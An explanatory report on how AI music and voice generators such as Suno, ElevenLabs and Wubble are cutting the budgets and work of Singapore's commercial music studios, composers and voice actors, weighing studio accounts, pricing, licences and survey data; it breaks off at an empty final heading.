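# AI-Generated Music and the Loss of Client Work at Singapore's Music Studios

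## What music studios sell and what AI tools offer their clients

Singapore's music studios are under pressure as clients turn to AI-generated music and voiceovers, according to *Singapore music studios feel the squeeze as clients turn to AI-generated content* (2026), a report by the Singapore news broadcaster CNA. Some firms told CNA that project budgets had fallen by up to 60 per cent.

A commercial music studio is usually a small company of composers, producers and audio engineers who make sound to order. They produce commissioned music, which a client pays for with one particular use in mind, such as a jingle for a supermarket advert or the strings under a bank's corporate video. Studios also record voiceovers, the speech that plays over an advert, video or announcement. In Singapore a voiceover often needs several versions, because the country has four official languages (English, Mandarin,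 Malay and Tamil) and a public campaign may use all of them. The rest of the work is sound design, which means building effects and atmospheres, such as the whoosh when a logo appears, and mixing, which means balancing speech, music and effects so that a listener can follow the words on a phone speaker.

The studios' clients are advertising agencies, brands' own marketing teams, broadcasters, government bodies, event organisers and video production companies. *Top Voiceover Companies in Singapore*, a page in the business directory Clutch, lists mostly video producers and marketing agencies that offer voiceover alongside filming, scriptwriting and animation. So the person who decides whether to hire a composer may well be a video producer who has already spent most of the film's fixed budget on the visuals.

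### One job, from brief to delivery

A bank might want a 60-second film for its website, with narration in English and Mandarin. Its agency sends the studio a brief containing a rough cut of the film, the script, a few adjectives and probably a reference track, an existing song with about the right feel. The studio quotes a price, and a composer writes a demo or two on a computer. The client picks one and asks for changes. The studio then brings in two voice actors and perhaps a guitarist and a singer. Someone from the agency listens as the voice actors read the script, and asks for another take with more warmth. An engineer edits the best takes, adds effects, mixes everything against the picture and exports versions in both languages and at several lengths. More changes tend to follow because senior staff at the bank only hear the film at this stage.

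The project budget is the total that the client allots to the job. A creative fee pays for composing and producing, and performers' fees go to the musicians, singers and voice actors. Studio time covers recording, editing, sound design and mixing. A quote may include one or two rounds of revisions and set a charge for any more. The usage fee pays for the right to use the recording in given media, places and periods, rather than for labour. A voice actor may charge far more for a ten-second line on national television than for the same line in an internal training video, and may charge again if the advert runs for a second year.

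Public prices for this work are scarce in Singapore. The firms on Clutch that state a minimum project size set it at $1,000 or $5,000, and most that state an hourly rate charge between $100 and $300. These are mainly video companies' prices, and audio accounts for only part of the price of a video, so they give only a rough sense of scale.

Long before AI, clients with little money could avoid most of these costs by using library music, which is ready-made music licensed from a catalogue. A video editor searches for something like "uplifting corporate piano", pays for a licence or a subscription, and adds the track to the film without needing a composer, musicians or a recording session, or having to wait. But the music wasn't written for the film, so the editor has to cut the pictures to fit the music or cut up the music, and can't ask a composer to rewrite part of it. Under an ordinary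 licence, a competitor can also use the same piece. Clients who commissioned music were paying to avoid these problems.

### How a music generator makes a track

An AI music generator is software that produces finished audio from a text description, lyrics or a sample. Suno, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, makes one of the best-known generators. WBUR's *Mass.-based AI song generator startup Suno angered the music industry* describes a session that a reporter watched in January 2026. Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, and a research scientist typed a few descriptive words (Afrobeat, flute, drums, 90 beats per minute) and got back a catchy rhythm. They thought the percussion needed work and refined the track with editing tools.

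The companies keep much of the design of their commercial models secret, but published research systems show the general method. Recordings have to be compressed before a model can handle them, because a CD stores 44,100 numbers per second for each stereo channel and predicting a song number by number would be very slow. Developers therefore train two neural networks together, an encoder that compresses a recording into a code and a decoder that rebuilds the sound from that code. Training adjusts both until the copy is close to the original. In MusicGen, which Meta released in 2023, the code has 50 steps per second and four numbers at each step. Each number identifies an entry in a learned table of 2,048 sound patterns, with the first number giving a coarse version of the sound and the other three correcting it. This reduces thirty seconds of audio from 960,000 numbers, at MusicGen's sampling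 rate, to 6,000.

Another network composes the music by generating new codes from a prompt. It is trained on the codes of a great many recordings, together with descriptions of them. Given the prompt c and all the codes so far, MusicGen estimates a probability for each possible next code, P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}, c), draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Chatbots write text in much the same way. Stable Audio, from Stability AI, works by removing noise. During training, its developers add random noise to compressed recordings and teach the network to estimate that noise. To make a track, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little on each of many passes, using the prompt on every pass, until a clean code for the whole clip remains. With either method, the decoder then turns the code into sound.

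People who use AI music tools generate a batch of tracks and choose from them, because generation involves chance and the same prompt gives a different result every time. The basic output is a finished mix, with no written score and no separate recording of the drums. Anyone who wants the drums quieter needs the track split into stems, the trade's word for separate instrumental and vocal layers. Changing only the chorus is relatively easy, because a model can keep the code for the music before and after it and generate the part in between again.

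### How software reads a script

Similar technology produces synthetic voices, which are speech generated from a script. The software has to interpret the script before it can read it aloud. In *Eleven v3 is Now Generally Available*, Reeve, whose company ElevenLabs sells speech and music software, gave the example of a phone number that begins with a plus sign, which a model has to identify as a phone number to pronounce it properly. A Singapore script would add acronyms, dollar amounts and Malay place names in the middle of English sentences.

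The software then typically converts the words into units of sound or text and predicts a compressed code for the speech, including its pitch, timing and emphasis. A decoder turns this code into audio. The software bases its prediction partly on a set of numbers that describes a voice, either a stock one or a copy of a real person's. A quick copy uses a short sample as a guide, while a more faithful one involves training the model further on a longer recording.

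Much of an actor's session is spent on direction, which a user of AI voice software types instead. ElevenLabs' *Introducing Eleven v3 (alpha)* described tags that users put in the script to make the voice whisper, sigh or sound excited, as well as dialogue between several speakers. In 2023 ElevenLabs added Chinese, Malay and Tamil to a model that already supported English, and a copied voice could speak all four. A bank could therefore use one recognisable voice in all of Singapore's official languages. A studio would struggle to match this, because very few actors could perform in all four. However, support for Tamil does not guarantee that a Tamil listener would find the voice natural.

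### What the tools cost and what a client may do with the output

Suno's Pro plan costs US$10 a month, or US$8 with yearly billing, and its Premier plan costs US$30, or US$24 with yearly billing, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. In June 2026, Pro's monthly credits were enough for up to 500 songs and Premier's for up to 2,000, according to the plan list in Suno's *Start making music for free*. By late November, Suno also offered a US$120 plan with 120 downloads a month, according to Toolradar's *Suno Pricing 2026* (2026).

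The main limit on Suno subscribers is now how many songs they can download. Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) caps Pro subscribers at 20 songs a month and Premier subscribers at 60 from 3 September, though they can buy more. Commercial rights cover only the songs that a subscriber downloads on a paid plan. The cap restricts a working agency less than these numbers suggest. According to Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*, subscribers can share and stream songs on the site without limit, a song and all its stems count as one download, and Premier subscribers can export without a cap from Suno Studio, the company's production software. An agency can therefore send its client links to dozens of candidates and download only the one chosen. At the monthly price, a subscriber who uses the full allowance pays about 50 US cents a song.

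AI editing tools now allow changes that library music never did. Shulman (2026), in *Introducing v6*, announced models that can change one section of a song on a plain-language instruction, such as giving the chorus to a gospel choir, or replace a single word of the lyric without changing the rest. A client who wants a different product name in the lyric no longer has to call the singer back. Users can also start from an image or a video. The same models generate up to eight minutes at a time and make sound effects, according to Suno's *What's new in v6?*.

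AI tools give clients weaker legal rights than a studio normally would. Suno passes on its own rights in a song but does not guarantee copyright or exclusivity, according to Terms.Law's *Suno AI Music Rights*. A later section covers how Singapore's law treats ownership of AI output. Music Business Worldwide noted that Suno bars even paying subscribers from commercial use of Remixes, which are reworkings of other users' songs. The rival generator Udio disabled downloads after its settlement with Universal Music Group in October 2025, which makes it useless for an advert.

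ElevenLabs sells speech and music under the same subscriptions. The table combines the prices and speech allowances in its *Flexible pricing for your needs* with the conditions in its *Music Terms* (2026), which date from October.

| Plan | US$ a month | Speech, minutes a month | Music, minutes a month | Who may subscribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starter | 6 | about 30 | 17 | Individuals |
| Creator | 22 | about 121 | 62 | Individuals |
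| Pro | 99 | about 600 | 304 | Individuals |
| Scale | 299 | about 1,800 | 1,100 | Individuals, or organisations with fewer than 10 employees |
| Business | 990 | about 6,000 | 4,800 | Individuals, or organisations with fewer than 50 employees |

Extra speech costs 17 to 20 US cents a minute on these plans, so one minute of narration in each of two languages for the bank's film would cost less than 50 cents. Paid plans also include a commercial licence and voice cloning.

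Music licences are more restrictive. Every plan in the table allows commercial use online and offline, but ElevenLabs excludes film, television, radio and all games except small independent ones. On a plain reading, this rules out television and radio adverts. Only a negotiated contract, Enterprise Music, removes the exclusion, and companies with 50 or more employees have to negotiate a contract for any medium. A café owner can use generated music in an Instagram advert for a few dollars, but the bank would have to negotiate a contract first. Banks and large brands are among the clients with the most to spend on commissioned music.

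ElevenLabs also forbids prompts that name an artist, songwriter, song, album, publisher or record label, so customers cannot describe what they want in the usual way, by asking for "something like this song". The company makes customers responsible for checking that a track is clear to use before they publish it. A client who commissions a piece would expect the composer to vouch for the music.

### A Singapore generator for business clients

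Wubble, a Singapore company, sells directly to the businesses that local studios serve, whereas Suno's public image is of people making songs for fun. Anand Roy, who had spent almost two decades at Disney, founded Wubble with Shaad Sufi in 2024. Ang (2026), in *Singapore-based startup founder Anand Roy thinks generative AI can help fix*, reported that customers can generate and edit music in more than 60 genres. The music is royalty-free, so buyers owe nothing further each time a track plays. Microsoft, HP, L'Oréal and NBCUniversal have used Wubble, and its music plays on the Taipei Metro.

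Wubble is listed in the company directory of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government agency for Singapore's media and technology industries. Its entry (IMDA, 2025) is sales copy that promises personalised music in seconds "at a fraction of current costs" but gives no price. The uses it lists are marketing and social media videos, sound for shops, game soundtracks and training videos, all of which studios also work on. However, Wubble's complaint is about licensing, which it describes as slow, expensive and impossible to customise. Roy told Ang much the same about licensing deals at Disney. Judging by the pitch, Wubble aims first to replace existing music, including library catalogues, and then composers.

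Musicians still get paid, but on different terms. Wubble might pay a studio in Buenos Aires once for ten hours of Latin music, then train its software on the recordings. Roy conceded that a one-off payment was not a perfect solution. It is a large change for session players, who used to earn a fee for each job and now earn a single fee, while the software does the later jobs.

When Ang spoke to Roy in January 2026, Wubble offered only instrumental music and sound effects. Roy planned to add voiceovers from written scripts by the end of the month, so that a business could do all its audio work in one place. Wubble would then also compete for voiceover work, the other half of a studio's trade.

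### What drops out of the budget

The table below breaks down a S$10,000 budget for the bank's film. The sums are illustrative and not taken from any studio's rate card. The last two columns show what would be left for the studio and its performers if the client generated the music, and if it also used synthetic voices.

| Part of the budget | Full job (S$) | AI music, human voices (S$) | AI music and voices (S$) |
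|---|---|---|---|
| Creative fee | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Musicians and singer | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Voice actors | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Recording the music | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Recording the voices | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Sound design and mixing | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Revisions | 500 | 200 | 0 |
| Usage fee for the music | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Usage fee for the voices | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 4,100 | 1,400 |

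Generated music alone cuts the job's budget by 59 per cent. Synthetic voices alone, with the composer still at work, would cut it by 27 per cent. The first figure is close to the steepest fall that studios described to CNA, but the match means little because a different split of the S$10,000 would change the figure. Losing the voice actors or trimming the mix would not cut the budget of a job like this one by anywhere near 60 per cent. A fall that large means either that the composing has gone or that the client has pointed to a US$10 subscription and negotiated down the price of every item. In the second case the budget still falls, but the studio does the whole job and no substitution has taken place, in the sense of a client using AI output for work it would otherwise have paid people to do.

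Someone using an AI music tool still has to write prompts, listen to many versions, fit the chosen one to the picture, check any Mandarin lyrics and make sure the tune doesn't copy an existing one. This work now likely falls to a video editor or a junior at the agency, whose hours are not counted in the audio budget. A studio composer could also subscribe to the tool and do the work, in which case the studio would still earn a creative fee, but a smaller one.

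Sound design and mixing are probably the safest items in the table for a television campaign with dialogue and effects. They are less safe for a plain web video, because AI-generated music arrives as a finished mix and a video editor can turn it down under the narration without an engineer.

A studio loses composing work to a generated track only if the client would otherwise have commissioned music. If the bank had always used library music for its web films, the track replaces a catalogue licence and the studio loses no creative fee.

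## What studios, composers and voice actors report

In CNA's report of 18 June 2026, which draws on studios' accounts, some firms say project budgets have fallen by up to 60 per cent. Studios know who contacts them and how much those clients offer to pay, but only a client knows whether it would have commissioned music if it had not used AI.

"Some firms" could mean two studios or twenty, and "up to" gives only the worst case. The sentence would be true if three studios had reported falls of 60, 15 and 5 per cent, an average of 27 per cent. It would also be true of a studio whose budgets had fallen by 60 per cent for web videos and not at all for television. A studio that counts from an unusually good year will also report a bigger drop.

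A client can spend less per project without spending less overall. For example, if a bank used to order one film with S$10,000 of audio and now orders five short clips with S$4,000 of audio each, its budget per project has fallen by 60 per cent but its total spending on audio has doubled. A client may also cut its audio budget because its whole marketing budget has shrunk, whether or not it uses AI.

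### What lower budgets do to a studio's income

A studio can lose money to AI in three ways. A client can leave and generate the audio itself, a client can stay but pay less, or a business that would have hired the studio can use an AI tool instead.

The table shows an imaginary studio that does ten jobs a month at S$5,000 each. In this example, every job takes 50 hours, whatever the client pays.

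| What happens | Monthly revenue (S$) | Fall in revenue | Average budget per job (S$) | Revenue per hour worked (S$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50,000 | none | 5,000 | 100 |
| Four clients pay 60 per cent less | 38,000 | 24 per cent | 3,800 | 76 |
| Four clients leave | 30,000 | 40 per cent | 5,000 | 100 |
| All ten clients pay 60 per cent less | 20,000 | 60 per cent | 2,000 | 40 |

A studio with ten clients on equal budgets could truthfully report that budgets had fallen by up to 60 per cent whether one, four or all ten clients had cut them. If only one had, the studio's revenue would fall by just 6 per cent. If four clients left, the average budget of the remaining six would not change, so the studio would have no fall in budgets to report, even though it would lose more money than if those four had stayed and paid less.

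Losing clients would at least free 200 hours of this studio's time to sell to someone else, whereas four discounted jobs would fill those hours at S$40 an hour. Discounted work compares less badly when a client brings its own generated music and pays only for the voices and the mix, because the studio then does less work.

Even the smallest fall in the table could be serious for a small company. If the studio spends S$35,000 a month on rent, salaries and equipment, it used to make a monthly profit of S$15,000. Four discounts would reduce that to S$3,000, and if four clients left, the studio would lose S$5,000 a month. The damage would be the same if four potential clients never called, but the owner would notice only that business was slow.

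### Clients who stay and pay less

Studios can describe discounts better than any other loss because they negotiate them. Some of the most detailed accounts come from China. Fees there are no guide to fees in Singapore, but clients' arguments for lower fees are probably more similar in the two countries.

Zhang Guangyi has arranged music for 15 years and runs a 40-square-metre studio that makes company theme songs, backing tracks and wedding songs. His trade changed in autumn 2024, when clients began offering a tenth of what he quoted, according to *你单曲循环的歌，正在被300元的AI音乐挤出歌单*, a November 2026 feature on the Chinese business site 钛媒体. One client asked why he still wanted 5,000 yuan (about US$750) when AI would give ten versions to choose from for 300 yuan (about US$45). Zhang's work has halved in two years.

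A producer known as Lao Zhou ("Old Zhou") gives a similar account in *音综变天* (莉拉, 2026), a report on Chinese television music shows. Clients now compare a producer's price with AI's, and their first offer is half what it used to be. If Lao Zhou turns a job down, another producer takes it. After eight years in the business, Lao Zhou has given up taxis for the subway and shared bicycles.

In both stories the client is still talking to a human. A client happy with the 300-yuan version would have had little reason to argue with Zhang, so the AI price was at least partly a bargaining tactic. The tactic works on Lao Zhou because other producers will accept the lower fee.

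Producers may also be using AI to undercut one another. Ma Chao, who manages a virtual band, told 莉拉 that producing an ordinary song used to cost over 10,000 yuan, and that many people now charge a few thousand or even a few hundred. Ma also said that most mainstream producers use AI without telling their clients, who would push the price down further if they knew. Ma works with AI music and may overestimate how widely others use it. If Ma is right, though, a studio can lose a job because of AI even when the client hires another producer instead of generating the music themselves.

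Zhang later started using AI too. It drafts the structure and style of a piece, and Zhang picks one of ten versions and reworks the bass, drums and strings. 钛媒体 reports that this is three times as fast as the old method. Zhang's quotes are 30 per cent lower, so each hour of work brings in about twice as much as before. 钛媒体 also reports that profits are better than two years ago, which is harder to believe because half as many jobs at 70 per cent of the price would bring in only 35 per cent of the old revenue. Perhaps the profit is per job, or the jobs have become bigger. CNA's 60 per cent figure is for budgets, not profits, and a lower budget hurts a studio less if its costs have fallen too.

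### Clients who leave

Shen Anyu, a 31-year-old from Xuzhou in eastern China, narrates short videos, many of them film summaries. 赖 and 张 (2026) reported in *AI“偷”走我的声音* that Shen first earned two or three yuan per 100 characters of script, and later about ten. In late 2023 a friend sent him a video whose narrator sounded just like him, because someone had cloned his voice.

The early AI copies of Shen's voice were clumsy, but they soon improved. By 2024 former clients had stopped hiring him and were using AI voices, according to Sixth Tone's *The Chinese Voice Actor Forced to Prove He’s Human*. Others offered him a much lower rate to use an AI version of his voice. 黄 (2026) reported in China Youth Daily's *配音员被AI“偷走”声音之后* that one person who had posted videos in that voice told Shen a seller had charged 688 yuan for lifetime use of it.

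Reports roughly agree on what Shen earns now but differ on what he earned before. 看看新闻's *被“偷”走的声音* (2026) put the fall at four fifths, to at most 5,000 yuan a month. 黄 gave a peak of nearly 20,000 yuan and current earnings of less than a quarter of the former level. Sixth Tone reported that he used to make around 10,000 yuan a month, and 30,000 in busy months. A drop to 5,000 yuan would be a loss of 50 per cent from Sixth Tone's ordinary month or 83 per cent from its busy one. The Singapore studios' figure must also depend on its starting point.

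Shen's clients left partly because of price and partly because video platforms recommend his recordings to fewer people. There are so many copies of his voice online that the platforms mistake his real recordings for AI, so a client who hires him may lose viewers. Singapore studios that record voices for television adverts or station announcements don't have this problem, so his losses are a poor guide to theirs.

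A client that asks for a discount may still leave within months of getting one. Ciya Liu, who dubs very short serial dramas made for phones, told Sixth Tone about a production company that made freelance dubbers choose between a 10 per cent pay cut and late payment. The company also indicated that it wouldn't work with them again because it was moving to AI-produced dramas.

Xu Ziqi, a voice actress, has seen her income rise while the market for voice work has weakened. She told Sixth Tone that audiobook jobs which once paid at least 80 yuan an hour now attract people willing to work for half that. Chat groups that used to list dozens of jobs a day may now list only a handful over several days. Xu moved from audiobooks into dubbing as AI took over narration, but she now sees AI taking over dubbing too and is thinking of leaving the industry.

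### Jobs that never reach a studio

Leo Sidran, an Oscar-winning composer and producer in the United States, told the news agency AFP in July 2025 that work had slowed sharply since late 2024 for him and others in the business. "I suspect that AI is a big part of the reason," he said in the AFP report, which Free Malaysia Today published as *AI bands signal new era for music business* (2025). He felt that clients who would once have come to him for original music or tracks from his library were using AI instead.

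Sidran was right to be cautious, because clients who stop calling rarely say why. The timing gives his suspicion some support, since Zhang's clients, on the other side of the world and in a different part of the trade, began offering lower prices that same autumn. Better AI tools would explain both changes, but the loss of one big American client would not. A general slump in advertising could also have hurt both of them, though it wouldn't explain why Zhang's clients could cite a 300-yuan alternative.

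Lisa Ristau founded the US voice agency Impressive Talent in 2017. The agency, which has since closed, supplied voices for political adverts, among other work. Advert makers usually hire an actor to read over the rough cut, and sometimes keep that actor for the finished advert. According to Campaigns & Elections' *A Voice Talent Agency Shut Down. Its Owner Says AI Bears Blame*, more and more of Ristau's clients were using AI voices for the rough cuts. This leaves actors with one less way to get hired for the finished advert.

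Much the same is happening to singers who record demos. Zhong Wen, a music director on Chinese television shows, told 莉拉 that AI-generated guide vocals are better than most people's demos and save the cost of hiring someone. Musicians still play in the live performance. In advertising, though, an agency that has spent three weeks editing a film to a generated track may well keep it, and a studio would never know there had been a job to bid for.

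Clients willing to pay a person a reasonable fee sometimes choose an amateur who uses an AI music generator. Xu Jing is 21, works in a print shop in a small Chinese town and by her own account can't sing in tune. She spent 3,980 yuan, nearly a month's wages, on an online course in making songs with AI. A local wedding planner later invited submissions for a proposal song and offered 3,000 yuan, about US$450. 钛媒体 reported that many people entered and Xu won with lyrics that mentioned the number 7 bus stop under the bridge where the couple had got engaged. Wedding songs had been part of Zhang's business.

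Other jobs disappear for reasons that have little to do with AI. Ristau called AI "a big factor" in closing the agency Impressive Talent, but also blamed falling pay rates, very late payments and productions moving abroad. Nobody can say whether the agency would have survived those other problems alone. 黄 reported that the voice actor Zhao Yunfei fell ill in 2024 and cut back on work just as AI copies of her voice were spreading. Any fall in her earnings that year would have had at least two causes.

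A composer can also lose a job to library music. The trade publication Marketing-Interactive reported on a company called made by ikigai, whose catalogue of human-composed tracks lets film-makers try music early in the edit instead of waiting days or weeks for a bespoke score. Its founder, Ryan Dickinson, said clients had been using the service for over a year. A composer who lost a film to this catalogue couldn't tell from the outside whether the job had gone to library music or to AI.

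### Whose stories reach the news

Reporters look for people who have been affected, and a studio with plenty of work has no particular reason to contact them. Campaigns also affect which stories spread. *‘I can’t be friends with the machine’* (Whiting, 2025) describes a video circulated by the Media, Entertainment and Arts Alliance, an Australian union that represents voice actors, in which the voice actor Thomas G. Burt explained what AI had done to his livelihood. Shen posted a video about his cloned voice in April 2026, and at least four news outlets told his story over the following months, so a count of articles would include the same voice actor at least four times.

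赖 and 张 mentioned a chat group of more than 400 voice actors who face the same problem as Shen, so his case is not isolated. But people join such a group because they have the problem, and Sixth Tone cited industry estimates that put China's voice workers in the hundreds of thousands, so we can infer very little from the group's size about how many others have lost work.

In Singapore, too, worries are easier to find than documented losses. The rapper Yung Raja makes videos with AI and is excited by it, but warned in SUTD's *Singapore music-makers like Yung Raja and Jack Neo in tune with AI* that it threatens the music industry if it takes jobs from creators. This is a recording artist's fear about the future, which is weaker evidence than a studio's report that its clients are already paying less.

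### Which jobs seem most exposed

The accounts show which work is vulnerable more clearly than how much of it has gone. Wang Xuan, who heads the composition department at the Communication University of China's school of music and recording arts, told 凤凰网 in *从"好歌难产"到"噪音过载" AI重塑音乐产业链隐忧浮现* (2026) that AI most easily replaces functional music, such as backing for short videos, cheap games and short dramas. Buyers of this music want it fast, cheap and good enough. Zhang lists similar jobs that he used to get: songs for company parties, music for short dramas and background music for shopping centres. Most of these clients cared more about avoiding mistakes than about how good the music was.

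Singapore studios do plenty of work that is closer to a company party song than to a feature film, such as a bank's web film or a training video. Clients for this work may be just as content with music that nobody notices. A client running a national campaign with actors, effects and four languages has more to lose if part of it sounds wrong.

Ma told 莉拉 that concerts in China were doing better than before, and that musicians and producers who could work on them had plenty to do. Most producers can't do concert work, and they have been cutting their prices to get studio work. Some clients still pay for live playing on recordings. In the summer of 2026, Zhang took on a film score for a client who allowed AI in the drafts but insisted on real instruments for every key passage. More than ten string players recorded it.

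## What Singapore's advertisers, agencies and studios are doing

Advertisers in Singapore are buying more AI-made advertising. Creative agencies that specialise in it told CNA that demand had increased sharply in six months (*As generative AI ads flood Singapore market*, 24 August 2026). That period began around February and includes the June week when CNA reported the studios' complaints about shrinking budgets.

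"Sharply" could describe a rise from two enquiries a month to six, or from fifty to a hundred, and the agencies have an interest in making AI advertising sound popular. A client can generate a film's pictures and still pay a composer to score it, but clients who use generated pictures probably use generated sound too. The Singapore start-up Dear.AI makes commercials without a physical shoot, generating both the locations and the people on screen (Lui, *From dog barks to digital sets*, 2025). With no shoot there is no recorded dialogue, so the client has to choose between a voice actor and a synthetic voice. A client that has already accepted generated faces is unlikely to object to a synthetic voice on principle.

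### Who is using AI, and for what

Brands' marketing teams also use AI themselves, without an agency. In October and November 2025, the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 100 executives in Singapore for the software company Adobe, which sells generative AI to marketers. Eighty per cent of brands reported that generative AI had helped them think up and create content faster, according to Adobe (2026). Even if the sample was random, that figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Across Asia Pacific, 71 per cent of organisations told Adobe that generative AI had enabled non-creative teams to produce content. This probably matters more to a studio than the gain in speed, because a marketing executive who can make a finished video has no reason to send out a brief.

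Adobe's "content" includes text and pictures, and its published results do not report audio separately. An earlier Adobe survey, from 2023, gives more detail on how people used the tools. Of the Singapore employees surveyed, 58 per cent used image generators for promotional material, 55 per cent used them for concepts and mock-ups, and half used chatbots for copy and research, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Is Gen AI the solution to SG firms making marketing dollar cuts?*. Marketing-Interactive did not list any music or voice uses. The survey also found that 94 per cent of employees had used generative AI in campaigns, while only 31 per cent said their company used it. If staff now use music generators in the same unofficial way, some clients may not know how much AI audio they are using.

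The photographer Geoff Ang told MS News, for *‘Current sentiment is doom & gloom’*, that AI images were becoming more common, especially in low-budget marketing. He expected photographers who work for big brands to lose the least. MS News had contacted him after a commuter noticed squiggly window grilles on a flood-safety poster in January 2026. PUB, the national water agency, said its poster combined real actors, photography and stock images with AI-generated water and background props. The closest equivalent to that mix in audio is a human voice over generated music.

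James Tan leads the Visual, Audio, Creative Content Professionals Association (VICPA), which represents Singapore's creative freelancers. He told MS News that the creative job market had grown overall, but that fewer jobs now required the skills people needed before generative AI. He considered voice actors among the most threatened, because software can fake their voices. VICPA did not have enough data to say how AI had affected its members' incomes, which makes the studios' estimates, such as the 60 per cent in CNA's June report, hard to check.

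One of the few documented cases of AI music in a local commercial job involves the film director Jack Neo. He wrote the lyrics for almost all the songs in his comedy *I Want To Be Boss*, which opened in January 2025, and used AI to compose the music. In July 2025, SUTD carried a report that Neo would make a birthday song the same way with the karaoke chain HaveFun, which its outlets would offer to customers. Commercial studios sell this kind of song, made for one business and one purpose. However, Neo may well have suggested a song that HaveFun would never have ordered from a composer.

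In the same report, Edmund Lam, chief executive of Compass, which collects royalties for Singapore's composers, called AI's impact so far "modest". He said local creators had not suffered widespread job losses, perhaps because the market is so small. He did not expect this to last, and named advertising, background music, games and content scoring as areas where AI could displace composers. The studios complained to CNA eleven months later. The situation may have changed quickly in between, but Compass is also poorly placed to notice this kind of loss, because it handles royalties, and a composer who loses the creative fee for a training video may not lose any royalties.

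### What the advertising regulator allows

Advertising rules in Singapore do little to discourage AI audio. The Advertising Standards Authority of Singapore (ASAS) does not consider AI objectionable in itself, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Misleading AI ad complaints on the rise, says ASAS*. It holds advertisers responsible for misleading content whatever tools they use, and labelling an advert "made with AI" is no defence. When someone complains, ASAS asks the advertiser to explain and substantiate the advert, then judges it against the advertising code.

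Few people complain about AI in adverts. Seven of the 379 pieces of feedback that ASAS received in 2025, or less than 2 per cent, concerned generative AI. That was still more than double the total for 2023 and 2024 combined, which can't have been more than three. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong told Parliament in February 2026, in *Written reply to PQs on regulations for advertisements that make false claims*, that the consumers' association and the competition commission had received no complaints about misleading AI-generated adverts. People complain when they feel deceived, so these low numbers don't rule out a great deal of AI advertising that nobody noticed.

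One of the complaints was about a telemedicine company's AI-generated video, in which a person who seemed real gave a first-person testimonial. The company then withdrew the advert and reviewed its procedures. A synthetic voice posing as a satisfied patient would raise the same objection, but generated piano music under a bank's web film would not mislead viewers about the bank.

ASAS also opposes vague, indiscriminate labels and wants labelling rules to focus on uses with a high potential to mislead. Most background music would presumably not need a label, so an advertiser could replace a composer with AI without telling the public. VICPA would prefer labels on any audiovisual work with AI-generated elements, so that people know what they are watching or hearing.

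### Whether clients are simply spending less

Studios might be earning less because their clients have less to spend on everything. Some Singapore brands were cutting back before AI music became a serious competitor. In Adobe's 2023 survey, 28 per cent of brands had already reduced their marketing and customer experience budgets and another 35 per cent planned to within a year, according to CIO World Asia's *Recent study reveals Singapore companies falling behind in generative AI uptake* (2023). If they all followed through, nearly two thirds would have made cuts by late 2024. The first cuts came about a year before clients in China began quoting AI prices to the arranger Zhang Guangyi, so AI music is very unlikely to have caused them.

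However, a survey from 2023 doesn't show how much clients had to spend in 2026. It also suggests that tight budgets and AI are hard to separate. To make their money go further, 70 per cent of the brands were turning to technology that made their work more efficient, and 59 per cent were implementing generative AI. Many of that 59 per cent had probably only just begun, given how few employees said their company used it.

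A studio can lose a job because of a smaller budget and an AI tool combined. Suppose the bank has S$6,000 for audio this year, down from S$10,000, and uses an AI tool instead of hiring the studio. Without AI, it might have bought library music, and the composer would have lost the work anyway. But it might instead have dropped the Mandarin version or asked the studio for something simpler. In either of those cases, the composer would have kept a smaller job, which is now lost because the bank used AI.

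Budgets have also been tight for companies that don't make music. Three Singapore production firms, Wave Films, Shooting Gallery Asia and True Colour Media, agreed to pool crews, studio space and equipment, as Marketing-Interactive reported in *Singapore studios band together to beat budget crunch for brands and agencies*. Jerry Koedding, the founder of Wave Films, said production budgets were tightening and firms had to work more closely together. Marketing-Interactive attributed the pressure to rising costs, competition from neighbouring countries and demand for a lot of content quickly, and did not list AI as a cause. A client that moves a shoot to Malaysia or the Philippines may well have the sound done there too, and a Singapore studio could easily blame AI for a job that went abroad.

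The advertising group Dentsu expects global advertising spending to grow by 5.0 per cent in 2026 (*Global Ad Spend Forecasts*). In December 2025, it reported that 86 per cent of chief marketing officers expected their budgets to rise over the next year (Marketing-Interactive, *Global ad spend set to surpass US$1 trillion in 2026*). If Singapore's advertisers are similar, a general shortage of money is a weaker explanation for a 60 per cent fall.

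But spending forecasts like Dentsu's mostly track what advertisers pay to place adverts, while studios depend on what advertisers pay to make them. If a company spends S$180,000 on placing adverts and S$20,000 on producing them one year, then S$200,000 and S$10,000 the next, its total spending rises by 5 per cent but production companies earn half as much from it. Dentsu lists online video and social media among the fastest-growing areas, and adverts there tend to be short and numerous, with a small budget for each.

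Clients' invoices could help show whether studios lost work mainly to AI music or to tighter budgets. If budgets were the reason, a client that cut its audio spending by 60 per cent should have made similar cuts to filming, editing, animation and library licences. If AI music were the main reason, the client would have stopped paying the composer but kept paying the camera crew. The comparison would work best for web films still shot with cameras, because AI threatens film crews' work too. No Singapore client or agency appears to have published these figures.

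### What official statistics can and can't show

Singapore appears to publish no official figures for the number, revenue or employment of studios that make commissioned music. Its official industry classification has a category for sound recording, which covers master recordings, studio services, audio for film and television, and post-production. A figure for this category would combine jingle studios with studios that record albums, and would leave out composers whose companies are registered as advertising businesses.

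The closest official evidence comes from a trade ministry study of how AI affects companies. In information and communications, firms that used AI gained 23 per cent in revenue and 19 per cent in headcount, according to a report that NTU (2026), a Singapore university, carried in August. These gains may not reflect how studios are doing, because software and telecoms companies dominate the broader media and information sector to which studios belong.

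Liu's study is also a poor guide to small studios because of how it identified AI users. Liu classed 8 per cent of companies as users, based on AI-related job advertisements on a government hiring portal. A four-person studio that pays US$10 a month for Suno doesn't advertise for AI engineers, so Liu would probably have classed it as a non-user. The same might be true of a design agency that had stopped hiring composers. The effects that studios complain about could therefore all have occurred among companies classed as non-users.

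### The reaction to National Day 2026

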